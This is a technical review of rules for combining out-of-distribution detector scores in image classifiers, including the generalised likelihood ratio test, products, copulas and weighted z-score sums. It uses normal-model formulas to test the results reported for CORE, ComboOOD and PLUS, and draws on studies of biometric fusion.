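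The 91.4% is an upper limit, not an achievable result, because the search used the OOD test data to choose among 1,001 sets of four detectors. The best set also depended heavily on the kind of anomaly. The best four for SSB-hard had no detector in common with the best four for SSB-easy, whose classes are much further from ImageNet's.

### A likelihood ratio for unknown shifts

Reehorst and Schniter take a different approach to the unknown shift. They assume that an OOD input raises the mean of every z-value by at least a small amount $\epsilon$, but by different and unknown amounts. Their generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) estimates the shifts separately for each input, by choosing the ones that make its scores most probable, and puts them into the likelihood ratio. With the signs reversed, the result is

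$$S(x) = \sum_i g(z_i), \qquad g(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } z \ge \epsilon,\\[2pt] \epsilon z - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 & \text{if } z < \epsilon . \end{cases}$$

Above $\epsilon$, a score's contribution grows with its square, so one very unusual score counts for more than several moderately unusual ones. Below $\epsilon$, the function is a nearly flat line. With the paper's choice of $\epsilon = 0.25$, a z-value of 3 adds 4.5 and a z-value of −1 subtracts only 0.28. In the plain sum, the z-value of −1 would cancel a third of the z-value of 3. If $\epsilon$ is very large, almost every score falls on the straight part of the function, and the GLRT ranks inputs as the sum does.

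The table compares the GLRT and Fisher's rule with the sum and the strict OR. Each figure is the calculated percentage of OOD inputs detected, assuming, as before, two independent normal scores and a 5% false alarm rate.

| OOD inputs | Sum | Fisher | GLRT | Strict OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shift A by 3 | 68 | 83 | 85 | 86 |
| All shift both scores by 2 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 77 |
| All shift A by 3 and B by −1 | 41 | 77 | 80 | 85 |

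In these cases, Fisher's rule and the GLRT are two or three points worse than the sum where the sum works best, but they recover most of what the sum loses to masking. In theory, both seem like better defaults than the sum for a developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect.

The measured advantage is much smaller. Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores from a classifier and from contrastive networks, which learn to recognise altered copies of the same image. They used CIFAR-10 and then SVHN as ID data, each with four OOD datasets. A third test used nine CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the tenth as OOD data. Bonferroni's rule, like Tippett's, uses the smallest p-value. The figures are average AUROC in per cent.

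| Experiment | GLRT | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 as ID data | 96.77 | 96.70 | 96.70 | 95.54 |
| SVHN as ID data | 99.28 | 99.26 | 99.16 | 98.83 |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out | 82.39 | 81.47 | 81.77 | 81.57 |

The GLRT outperforms Stouffer's method by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.62 points. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a 5% false alarm rate, it detects 86.2% of OOD images, compared with 86.3% for Stouffer's method and 79.2% for Bonferroni. The strict OR again performs poorly when there are many overlapping scores.

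The GLRT's largest margin over Stouffer's method comes from the hardest task, but there it wins on only six of the ten left-out classes and loses on the other four. The choice of $\epsilon$ also slightly weakens the comparison, because Reehorst and Schniter fixed it at 0.25 after examining how it affected detection of CIFAR-100 images, one of the OOD sets in their evaluation. That choice could have helped the GLRT enough to account for a margin of 0.07 points.

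The GLRT formula above treats the scores as independent, although they are correlated. When Reehorst and Schniter accounted for the correlation by putting the measured ID covariance into the test, average AUROC fell from 96.8% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 97.9% on SVHN.

Suppose, for example, that two z-scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ID data. Their common movement then has a variance of 1.8 and their disagreement a variance of 0.2. The correction divides by these variances, so it weights disagreement nine times as heavily as an equal amount of common movement. If OOD inputs mainly raise both scores together, the correction gives more weight to the less useful signal. Reehorst and Schniter found that the combinations of scores that varied most on ID images also tended to detect OOD images best. The theoretical weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ would be optimal if ID and OOD inputs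 shared a covariance matrix, but checking this requires OOD data.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Some detectors multiply their scores. NNGuide multiplies energy by nearest-neighbour similarity, and CSI uses a product in part of its formula. Multiplying positive scores is equivalent to adding them on a logarithmic scale.

Ranking images by the product of their scores doesn't depend on the scores' units, because doubling all values of one score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. The ranking does depend on where each score's zero lies. Consider two images with confidences of 10 and 5 and similarities of 0.4 and 0.7. Their products are 4.0 and 3.5, so the second looks more anomalous. If every confidence rises by 10, the products become 8.0 and 10.5, and the order reverses. Neither change affects a standardised sum. A product can also give a badly wrong ranking when one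 factor is negative, because that factor reverses the direction of the other score.

Reehorst and Schniter replaced CSI's original formula with the GLRT on the same 12 scores. At a 5% false-alarm rate, average detection rose from 75.0% to 84.7% with SVHN as ID data, and from 80.4% to 81.6% with CIFAR-10. These gains are far larger than the GLRT's lead over Stouffer's method, which suggests that putting scores on a proper common scale matters more than the exact rule used to combine them. However, CSI's formula mixes products, sums and division by averages, so the product may not be the main reason it detected less.

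*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) multiplies the p-value of an ordinary OOD score by a score based on logical rules, and flags inputs with a low product. For traffic signs, separate networks recognise the class, colour and shape of a sign, and the rules state which combinations are normal. For instance, a stop sign should be a red octagon. Each rule has a weight learned from ID data. The rule-based score is the total weight of the rules a sign satisfies, so a higher score means a more plausible sign.

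A p-value near zero brings the product close to zero, but a broken rule only removes its own weight from the total. If the 43 rules for traffic signs had equal weights, one violation would lower the product by about 2%. An image with a strange combination of colour and shape can therefore still pass if its ordinary score is normal.

Multiplication nevertheless improved results in most tests. On traffic signs, the AUROC was 86.2% for the rules alone, 99.80% for an ensemble of networks, and 99.89% for their product. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, multiplication raised the ensemble's AUROC from 83.4% to 90.4% and the Mahalanobis score's from 95.1% to 96.0%.

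This works only if the p-value is accurate. Kirchheim and Ortmeier estimate it by fitting a distribution to the ordinary detector's ID scores. With a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for a long tail, combining the rules with ViM gave 99.80%. With a normal distribution it gave 98.13%, less than the 99.47% of ViM alone. Assuming the wrong shape therefore lowered the result by 1.7 points for this product, compared with 0.3 points for the z-score mean in *Combine and Conquer*. The product is more sensitive because a poor fit in the tail can change a p-value, and therefore the product, by a factor of a hundred.

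These experiments varied the normalisation but always multiplied the two scores, so they don't show whether adding them would have worked just as well.

### More flexible boundaries

A sum always gives a straight boundary between the inputs it flags and those it accepts. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* tests four rules that allow boundaries of other shapes, using 28 detectors and three in-distribution datasets.

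Majority vote flags an input as OOD if at least half of the detectors do, so with two detectors one flag is enough. The empirical distribution rule computes the share of ID inputs that are no more anomalous than the new one on every score, and flags the input if this share is high. The copula rule estimates the same share by modelling each score's distribution and then the dependence between the scores. The last rule, centre-outward quantiles, matches the ID scores to points on nested spheres and flags any input that falls outside a chosen sphere.

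The empirical distribution and copula rules are close to an AND, so masking is severe. For two independent scores, the share is the product $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and 5% false alarms require a threshold of about 0.70. The detector then flags an input only if it is more anomalous than about 70% of ID inputs on each score, however extreme one of them is. A strict AND would require 78%.

But on pairs of detectors, these rules did about as well as the strict OR. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD tests for the three ID datasets.

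| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best individual detector in each test | 88.0 |
| Best pair, majority vote (strict OR) | 89.1 |
| Best pair, empirical distribution | 89.4 |
| Best pair, copula | 89.5 |
| Best pair, centre-outward quantiles | 89.5 |

Rules as different as an OR and a near-AND performed within half a point of each other, probably because each rule was tested with its own pair of detectors, chosen from 378 candidates using OOD data from the same datasets as the final test. A search this thorough can find a pair that suits almost any rule. Correlation between the detectors' scores also makes the rules behave more alike. The choice of detectors seems to have mattered more than the shape of the decision boundary.

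Larger sets of detectors improved some results. The best copula combinations of up to four detectors raised AUROC from 86.6% to 90.7% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, but the same search method raised it only from 80.4% to 80.6% on near-OOD data. Using more than four detectors did not improve results further and sometimes lowered AUROC.

None of the four rules is a standardised sum, so the study can't show that a flexible boundary is better than a straight one. A flexible boundary also needs more ID data than a sum, because the detector has to learn how the scores vary together.

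### Weights learned from OOD examples

Logistic regression can learn the weights from ID and OOD examples. Under the normal model with a shared covariance matrix, its weights converge to those of the likelihood ratio as the number of examples grows. It also handles correlation between the scores correctly, because it is fitted to OOD scores as well as ID scores.

Such weights may not suit later anomalies. If the examples shift only score A, logistic regression gives A all the weight. If later anomalies shift only B, by 3, the learned rule catches 5% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. The equal-weight sum catches 68% at the same rate.

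Kirchheim and Ortmeier ran into this problem when they learned logical rules instead of weights. Faces have no obvious equivalent of the red octagon, so they searched 702 candidate rules for those that best separated faces from a dataset of textures. Without a penalty for complexity, the search selected 40 rules and overfitted. Requiring each new rule to raise AUROC by at least one percentage point reduced the set to five.

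They then repeated the search with each of their other OOD datasets and tested the rules on the datasets that the search had not used. The combined detector usually beat the Mahalanobis score alone. The exception was the detector found using Gaussian noise, which did worse. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so rules that separate it from faces may not help with realistic images.

The study of 28 detectors also tested combinations chosen with proxy data, an outside dataset separate from the OOD data in the final test. Many of these combinations balanced near-OOD and far-OOD performance better than any single detector. But each search returned 9 to 18 promising combinations, and a developer without real OOD data would still have to pick one.

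## When should two detectors beat the better one?

A developer without OOD examples can't learn how to weight the two detectors, so they usually add the z-scores with equal weights. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman describes two conflicting intuitions about adding a weak test to a strong one. People expect the extra information to help, but they also expect the combination to average the two tests and so perform worse than the strong one alone. For normally distributed scores, a short formula shows which intuition applies.

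### The separation of a sum

Suppose each z-score has a standard deviation of 1 on both ID and OOD inputs, and OOD inputs raise the means by $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1 \ge d_2$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together within each group. The mean of the sum rises by $d_1 + d_2$ and its variance is $1 + 1 + 2\rho$, so the separation between the groups, in standard deviations, is

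$$d'_{\text{sum}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'_{\text{sum}}}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

A detector with an AUROC of 80% has a separation of 1.19. Adding the scores of two such detectors doubles the shift to 2.38. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation grows only to 1.41, so the separation rises to 1.68 and the AUROC to 88.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.73 and the AUROC is 83.4%. With a correlation of 1, the scores are identical and the AUROC stays at 80%.

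The sum beats the stronger detector when $d'_{\text{sum}} > d_1$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1 .$$

The weaker detector therefore needs at least 41% of the stronger one's separation if the scores are uncorrelated, 73% if their correlation is 0.5, and 100% if it is 1. The table gives this condition as the AUROC, in per cent, that the weaker detector must exceed.

| Stronger detector | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
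|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 77 |
| 90 | 70 | 77 | 83 | 87 |
| 95 | 75 | 83 | 89 | 92 |

Adding a detector that is too weak can make the sum much worse than the better detector alone. For example, adding an uncorrelated detector at chance level to a 90% detector lowers performance to 82%, because the added detector contributes noise but no signal. If the two detectors have a correlation of 0.5, performance falls to 77%.

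When the variances are equal, AUROC and the detection rate at any fixed false-alarm rate both increase with $d'$, so the break-even point is the same for both metrics.

### Better than average, but not always better than the best

The standard deviation of the sum can't exceed 2, even with perfectly correlated scores, so the sum's separation is at least $(d_1+d_2)/2$, the average of the two detectors' separations. If both detectors do better than chance, the sum's AUROC is also at least the average of theirs. Using the sum is then at least as good, on average, as picking one of the two detectors at random, but it can be worse than using the stronger detector if the developer knows which one that is.

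The same distinction appears in *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication* (Poh and Bengio, 2005), a study of systems that check a person's claimed identity by face or voice. Each system gives a score, and the combined system averages these scores. Poh and Bengio show that the variance of the combined score can't exceed the average variance of the individual scores, although it may exceed the smallest.

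Their break-even condition looks different from the one above. They rescale the scores so that the gap between genuine users and impostors is the same for every system, which means that a weaker system has a larger variance. Averaging then helps if

$$\sigma_2^2 < 3\sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Under Poh and Bengio's scaling, with uncorrelated scores, the weaker system's standard deviation must be less than $\sqrt 3$ times the stronger one's. The weaker system therefore needs 58% of the stronger one's separation, compared with 41% for z-scores, because equalising the gaps gives the noisier score more influence, while z-scores give both scores the same influence. A partner for a detector with an AUROC of 90% would need an AUROC of 77% under Poh and Bengio's scaling and 70% with z-scores.

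Adding a weaker test's score to a stronger one's can reduce errors even when combining their yes-or-no decisions increases them. Suppose test A wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs and misses 1% of anomalies, while test B makes 10% of each error. If the tests are independent and keep their thresholds, flagging an input when either test does cuts misses to 0.1% but raises false alarms to 10.9%. Flagging it only when both do swaps these two figures. Either way, the average of the two error rates rises from 1% for test A alone to 5.5%. Under the normal model, adding the scores and choosing a new threshold lowers both error rates to about 0.5%.

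### Giving the weaker detector less weight

If the stronger score has a weight of 1 and the weaker one a weight of $w$, the separation and the break-even condition become

$$d' = \frac{d_1 + w d_2}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 + 2\rho w}}, \qquad \frac{d_2}{d_1} > \frac{\sqrt{1+w^2+2\rho w}-1}{w} .$$

The table applies these formulas to a detector with an AUROC of 90%. The middle columns give the AUROC its partner must exceed, and the last two give the AUROC of the sum with an uncorrelated partner. All figures are percentages except the weights.

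| Weight on partner | AUROC needed, ρ = 0 | AUROC needed, ρ = 0.5 | Sum with a chance-level partner | Sum with a 90% partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 83 | 81.8 | 96.5 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 80 | 87.4 | 95.7 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 77 | 89.3 | 94.0 |

Halving the partner's weight lowers the AUROC by less than a point if the partner is as good as the main detector, and raises it by more than five points if the partner is useless. This supports the weight of 0.5 that PLUS gives its added distance. But it requires knowing which detector is better. Giving the 90% detector half the weight of a useless one would lower the AUROC to 72%.

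As the weight approaches zero, the break-even ratio approaches $\rho$. An uncorrelated partner that is at all better than chance therefore helps if its weight is small enough. A partner with a correlation of 0.5 needs more than half of the main detector's separation before any positive weight will help.

The best weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, give a squared separation of

$$d'^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2} .$$

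This is never smaller than $d_1^2$, so adding a second detector with ideal weights can't lower the AUROC. But if $d_2$ is less than $\rho d_1$, the ideal weight on the second score is negative. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 90% has a correlation of 0.5 with one at chance level. Subtracting half of the second score from the first raises the AUROC to 93%, because it removes some of the noise that the scores share.

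Negative weights are risky for an anomaly detector, though, because a new kind of anomaly that raised the second score would make the input look more normal. The ideal weights also depend on $d_1$ and $d_2$, which a developer can't measure without OOD inputs. A developer can use ID data to measure the correlation and calculate how good the second detector must be, but not to check whether it is that good.

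Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that ComboOOD combines its two terms by a rule that does not depend on the data. They plan to investigate data-driven rules that use the kurtosis (tail heaviness) of the ID and OOD distributions. ID kurtosis could show that one score needs a different scaling, but it does not directly show which score will respond more strongly to anomalies.

### Adding more detectors

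For $k$ z-scores with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the separation of their sum is

$$d' = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sqrt{k\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}} .$$

If all the detectors have the same separation $d$, the separation of their summed score approaches $d/\sqrt\rho$ as more are added. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is $\sqrt 2$ times the separation of one detector, which is what two uncorrelated detectors achieve. Five detectors with an AUROC of 80% each and correlations of 0.5 reach 86.1%, and fourteen reach 87.5%. Adding more cannot raise the AUROC above 88.3%.

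In *Combine and Conquer*, the z-score mean of fourteen detectors beat the best single detector by only 0.9 points. Many of those detectors use the same features or logits, so much of their noise is probably shared, which could help explain the small gain. Their unequal performance would also limit it.

Correlation also raises the separation a new detector needs to improve the sum. If the sum contains five equally good, uncorrelated detectors, a sixth improves it if its separation is at least 48% of each existing detector's. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 92%. A detector that performs well alone may then worsen the result if it is slightly worse than the existing ones.

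Outlier ensembles combine several detectors of unusual data points. According to *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles*, a detector's error consists of its squared bias and its variance, and an ensemble is meant to reduce one or the other. Averaging reduces the variation that detectors don't share, but it can't remove a mistake they all make, such as rating a dog as normal because the network gives it the features of a cat. Aggarwal and Sathe write in *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles* that averaging and taking the maximum affect bias and variance quite differently.

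Aggarwal (2013), in *Outlier Ensembles*, warns that bad models can dilute an average. His example is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The result depends on how many neighbours are used. If most of the tested settings miss a difficult outlier, averaging all the scores hides the results of the few that found it.

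The maximum resists dilution better than the sum does, but added noise still weakens it because chance raises some normal points more than others. In the calculation for one score shifting by 3, increasing the number of independent scores from two to ten lowered detection under a strict OR from 86% to 68%. Aggarwal argues that with many detectors chance raises the maximum for all points alike, which leaves the ranking robust, but this is true only of the average increase.

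### Three meanings of independence

Orthogonal features, uncorrelated scores and failures on different inputs are separate properties, though discussions of combined detectors often treat them as the same. Only the third directly describes whether one detector catches what the other misses.

Orthogonality is a relation between two parts of a single feature vector. Suppose three images have the features (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The horizontal and vertical parts of each vector are perpendicular, but they have the same length, so two scores based on these lengths would be perfectly correlated across the images.

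*CORE* makes its two feature parts orthogonal in all five networks, so orthogonality can't explain why the correlation between its two scores on ID images ranges from 0.06 to 0.49.

The correlation also depends on how researchers group the images. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. Both are higher than the same networks' correlations on ID images (0.08 and 0.32) and their average correlations on OOD images (0.07 and 0.15). This is probably because the higher figures pool ID and OOD images.

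Pooling in-distribution and OOD images creates a correlation between two scores whenever both separate the groups. If the scores are uncorrelated within each group but both shift by 1.5 within-group standard deviations on OOD images, their correlation in an equal mixture of the groups is 0.36. A pooled correlation therefore makes two good detectors look more redundant than they are. Pooling may also inflate the correlation of 0.75 that Yang and colleagues report between NNGuide's two components on ResNet-18, although it is unlikely to account for all of it.

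A correlation near zero isn't necessarily a good sign, because a random number generator is uncorrelated with every detector. Yang and colleagues make this point about ComboOOD, whose components have a correlation of −0.06 on ResNet-18. They attribute the low correlation to the Mahalanobis component, which had an AUROC of 50% in their analysis and so contributed only noise. The reasoning is sound, but the 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the full detector's 97.9% on house numbers.

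Whether two detectors fail on different inputs depends on which OOD inputs each one misses. Suppose each detector misses 40 of 100 OOD images. They could both miss the same 40, or they could have no misses in common. If the failures are independent, they share 16 misses on average. The correlation between their scores on ID images can't distinguish these cases, because it describes only how the scores vary together on normal inputs.

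The correlation on OOD images is more informative. If half the OOD images shift only score A by 3 standard deviations, the other half shift only score B by 3, and the scores are otherwise independent, their correlation on OOD images is −0.69. *CORE*'s average OOD correlations are all slightly positive, from 0.05 on Swin-B to 0.30 on WideResNet. They show no sign that the scores detect such clearly separate groups of images, although a positive correlation within each group could hide a weaker separation. Yang and colleagues don't report how many OOD images both scores miss, which would test this directly.

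### Does the formula predict *CORE*'s results?

We can roughly test the formula by converting the average AUROCs of *CORE*'s energy and membership scores into separations and entering them with the measured ID correlations. AUROCs are in per cent, and gains are in percentage points over the better component.

| Setting | ID correlation | Predicted AUROC | Observed AUROC | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
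|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 85.2 | 82.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.32 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.07 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.06 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The formula correctly predicts that the sum will beat both components in all five settings. This was an easy test, because the weaker component always has at least 80% of the stronger one's separation, which is above the break-even ratios of 46% to 73%.

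It does much worse at predicting how large the gains will be. It overestimates four of them, by 1.5 to 4 points, and it predicts the smallest gain for WideResNet, whose actual gain is the largest. ResNet-18 has almost uncorrelated scores but gains only half as much as WideResNet.

The components' relative strength explains part of this difference. On WideResNet, the weaker component has 96% of the stronger one's separation, compared with 80% on ResNet-18. But the formula already accounts for relative strength and still ranks WideResNet last.

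Yang and colleagues interpret the WideResNet result in two conflicting ways. They present its large gain as evidence that combining scores matters most when both are individually weak, but they also say that the two scores are highly correlated there, which makes them redundant and explains why *CORE* ranks only third. The gain over the component scores is more relevant than the ranking, and it is largest on WideResNet. The ranking is poor evidence of redundancy because it also depends on the other detectors, and *CORE* is only 0.1 points behind second place.

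Poh and Bengio also found that correlation alone is a poor guide to a pair's error rate. They formed 70 pairs from five face and voice systems under seven test conditions. Pairs of the same kind, such as two face systems, had more strongly correlated scores than pairs of a face and a voice system. But error rate showed no clear trend with correlation, because the systems also differed in quality, and a weakly correlated pair of poor systems can do worse than a strongly correlated pair of good ones.

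### Why the real gains are smaller

One likely reason for the overestimates is that the calculation uses averages over eight OOD datasets. Suppose two uncorrelated scores each have an AUROC of 65% on a hard dataset and 95% on an easy one, for an average of 80%. Their sum reaches 70.7% on the hard dataset and 99.0% on the easy one, which averages 84.9%. Putting the 80% averages into the formula gives 88.3%. This prediction is 3.4 points too high because the easy dataset leaves little room for improvement and the scores contain little signal on the hard one.

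The results on *CORE*'s networks mostly fit this explanation. On WideResNet, the energy score's AUROC varies by four points between datasets, from 74.6% to 78.7%, and the formula does not overestimate the result. On the other four networks, the AUROC varies by at least 12 points, and the formula overestimates every result.

ResNet-50 is a partial exception, because its energy results vary the most, by 21 points, but its overestimate is the smallest of the four. The membership score may be strong on some of the datasets where energy is weak, which would offset the error from averaging. *CORE*'s large improvement on ImageNet-O is consistent with this. Testing this properly would require the membership results for each dataset.

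The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same on ID and OOD images. The average of the two correlations is a better input, because AUROC compares one image from each group and so depends on the variance of both. On WideResNet, using the average changes the prediction from 80.1% to 80.9%, compared with the observed 80.8%. It makes little difference on the other networks and slightly increases the overestimate on ResNet-50.

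Unequal variances seem less important. If both scores have a larger spread on OOD images than on ID images, and the increase is the same for both, the components' AUROCs and the sum's AUROC fall consistently, so the prediction for uncorrelated scores does not change. If the OOD standard deviation is 1 for one score and 2 for the other, the AUROC of the sum of two uncorrelated 80% detectors falls from 88.3% to 87.7%. An error of four points would require a much larger mismatch.

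Non-normal scores could matter more, but assuming normality sometimes works surprisingly well. Poh and Bengio tested this assumption on 1,186 sets of biometric results, in which only about a quarter of the score distributions passed a normality test. They used the means and standard deviations to predict each set's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.957. When two sets were compared, the predictions identified the one with the lower error rate 89% of the time.

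Poh and Bengio suggest that the prediction may have held up because the scores of genuine users and of impostors each had a single peak. The scores of OOD images may have more than one, because even a single OOD dataset can contain both obviously foreign images and images that look almost normal. Such a mixture can cause the same overestimate as averaging over easy and hard datasets.

### Why equal weights work for *CORE*

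*CORE*'s average AUROC changes by less than a point as the split between energy and membership goes from 30:70 to 70:30. Yang and colleagues find that performance peaks near equal weights in all five settings, and conclude that a 50:50 split is a robust default that needs no tuning.

The formula accounts for this flat response. Given the components' average AUROCs and correlation, it predicts a loss of 1.1 to 1.4 points at 30:70 and 70:30, and of about four points at 10:90 and 90:10. The measured losses are smaller, at most 0.8 and 2.4 points respectively, which is expected because the total gain is also smaller than predicted.

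The peak falls near equal weights because the two scores are similarly strong. Given their separations and correlations, the formula for the best weights assigns energy between 45% and 56% of the total weight in every setting. Equal weights are close to ideal for these two scores on these benchmarks, but they aren't a safe default for other pairs. If one uncorrelated score had three times the separation of the other, the best split would be 75:25, and a 50:50 split would do worse than the stronger score alone.

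## What gains and losses have experiments found?

Equal weights suit *CORE* because its two scores are about equally good, but many pairs of detectors are less well matched. PLUS, the largest test of a standardised sum on such pairs, adds one new score to 18 existing detectors. This raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18, but the version presented as the main example beats the best single detector by little more than a point at most. ComboOOD and the Multi-Method Ensemble, which combine scores without standardising them, also gain on average and lose on some individual datasets.

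### One score added to 18 detectors

Shin and Kim designed their score for near-OOD images, which activate much the same features as ID images do. It measures how unusual an image is along the directions in which its predicted class is most active.

To find these directions, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from at most 32 directions out of a dictionary of 6,144. For each class, they select the 16 directions that are most active on its training images. They then compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the class's features within the space that these directions span. The new score is the squared Mahalanobis distance in the space of the predicted class:

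$$s_{\text{sub}}(x) = (q-\mu_{\hat y})^\top \Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1} (q-\mu_{\hat y}), \qquad q = Q_{\hat y}^\top(\bar z - b).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the feature vector scaled to length one, $b$ is a constant vector that the autoencoder learns, and $Q_{\hat y}$ projects onto the 16 dimensions. With so few dimensions, each class can have its own covariance matrix: 300 images per class are enough to estimate the 136 distinct entries of a 16-dimensional matrix reasonably well, whereas a 768-dimensional matrix has almost 300,000 distinct entries.

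If $s_A$ is the score of an existing detector, the combined score is

$$S(x) = \frac{s_A(x)-m_A}{\sigma_A} + 0.5\,\frac{s_{\text{sub}}(x)-m_{\text{sub}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}}} .$$

Shin and Kim tested this sum on seven ImageNet classifiers, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD data. Near-OOD AUROC, averaged over the two datasets, rose in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier. When the two datasets are counted separately, AUROC fell in only one of 252 comparisons, by 0.23 points. Near-OOD FPR95 got worse in four of the 126 combinations, by at most 1.7 points.

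The largest gains are the least informative because they come from detectors that perform very poorly on their own. Adding the new score to GradNorm on ViT-B/16 raised its result on near-OOD images from 39.3% to 59.4%, which is still poor. On iNaturalist, the result rose from 42.4% to 74.1%, but the new score alone reaches about 89%, so the sum was about 15 points worse than one of its components. The count of 126 improvements compares each sum with the original detector, not with the better of the two components.

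Gains on strong detectors are smaller but more meaningful. For normalised Mahalanobis, near-OOD AUROC rose by 1.2 points on ViT-B/16, 1.9 on Swin-T and 3.5 on ResNet-50.

### Where the new score does harm

Far-OOD AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Of the 57 comparisons where it did not rise, 38 are on Textures, a set of images of surface patterns without objects. Shin and Kim attribute this to such images deviating little within the predicted class's subspace. On the transformers, the new score alone reaches an AUROC of only about 74 to 78% on Textures.

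On ViT-B/16, combining scores helped only the weaker detectors. All nine that had scored below 87% on Textures improved, while all nine that had scored above 88% got worse. Normalised Mahalanobis, for example, fell from 90.9% to 89.2%.

The normal model predicts this kind of dilution. Adding a score with an AUROC of 76% at half weight to a detector with an AUROC of 91% lowers the detector's AUROC if the correlation between the two exceeds about 0.35. Shin and Kim report rank correlations of up to 0.83 between the new score and the existing ones. Normalised Mahalanobis is probably among the existing scores more strongly correlated with the new one, since both measure the same kind of distance on the same features.

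Average AUROC can rise despite these losses. Adding the new score to KNN on ViT-B/16 raised average far-OOD AUROC from 90.7% to 91.7% but lowered AUROC on Textures from 91.1% to 89.7%.

For normalised Mahalanobis on ViT-B/16, even the average results include a loss. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.87% to 81.09%, while far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.29% to 92.26%. The AUROC of a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts, so the new score improves overall AUROC if at least 46% of the OOD images are near-OOD.

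Whether the overall result is a gain or a loss therefore depends on how the scores are averaged across datasets. Shin and Kim's overall average weights the five datasets equally, so near-OOD datasets make up 40% of it, and it falls from 87.92% to 87.79%. Weighting the near-OOD and far-OOD groups equally would instead give a gain of about 0.1 points.

### New information, or just a second detector?

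Combining two detectors often helps, regardless of which two are used. To check for this effect, Shin and Kim replaced the new score with each of six existing detectors in turn, keeping its weight at one half. The middle columns give the average gain in near-OOD AUROC over the original detector, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of detectors, out of 17, that gained more from the new score than from normalised Mahalanobis.

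| Classifier | Adding the new score | Adding an existing detector | New score better than normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 17 |
| Swin-T | 6.6 | 4.1 | 14 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 16 |
| MaxViT-T | 5.8 | 4.2 | 9 |

An ordinary second detector provides between 39% and 94% of the gain, so much of the benefit doesn't require a new score. The comparison also favours the new score somewhat, because the six alternatives include ASH, which probably lowers the average for existing detectors. ASH's near-OOD AUROC is 53% on ViT-B/16 and 46% on Swin-T. Normalised Mahalanobis is a stronger baseline. The new score beat it in 98 of 119 cases overall, but in barely half of the cases on MaxViT-T.

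Shin and Kim then added the new score to pairs of existing detectors. This improved near-OOD AUROC for all 714 pairs, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average depending on the classifier. This is better evidence that the score contains information the others lack, since a redundant score should have made at least some pairs worse. They don't report the effect of adding a third existing detector to the same pairs, so some of this gain may also come from adding any third detector.

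Another control used 16 random directions per class instead of the most active ones. Adding the resulting distance to normalised Mahalanobis lowered average near-OOD AUROC from 77.8% to 77.7%, whereas using the most active directions raised it to 79.7%. The choice of directions therefore matters, but using an autoencoder to find them may not. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a class's features vary most, also averaged 79.7% and beat the autoencoder on five of the seven classifiers. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it was never more than 0.9 points behind the best alternative, while principal component analysis was up to 1.9 points behind.

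### How much weight should the new score get?

Shin and Kim say they fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance, reasoning that an established detector deserves more trust than a new signal. They then varied the weight, using normalised Mahalanobis as the other score. Near-OOD AUROC levelled off at a weight of around 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept rising on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. Far-OOD AUROC typically peaked at a weight near 0.25 and then declined.

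A weight of 0.25 would keep most of the near-OOD gain and lose less on far-OOD images. The researchers kept 0.5 because switching would have meant tuning the weight on OOD data. Their results are more believable because they didn't choose the weight to suit the test sets.

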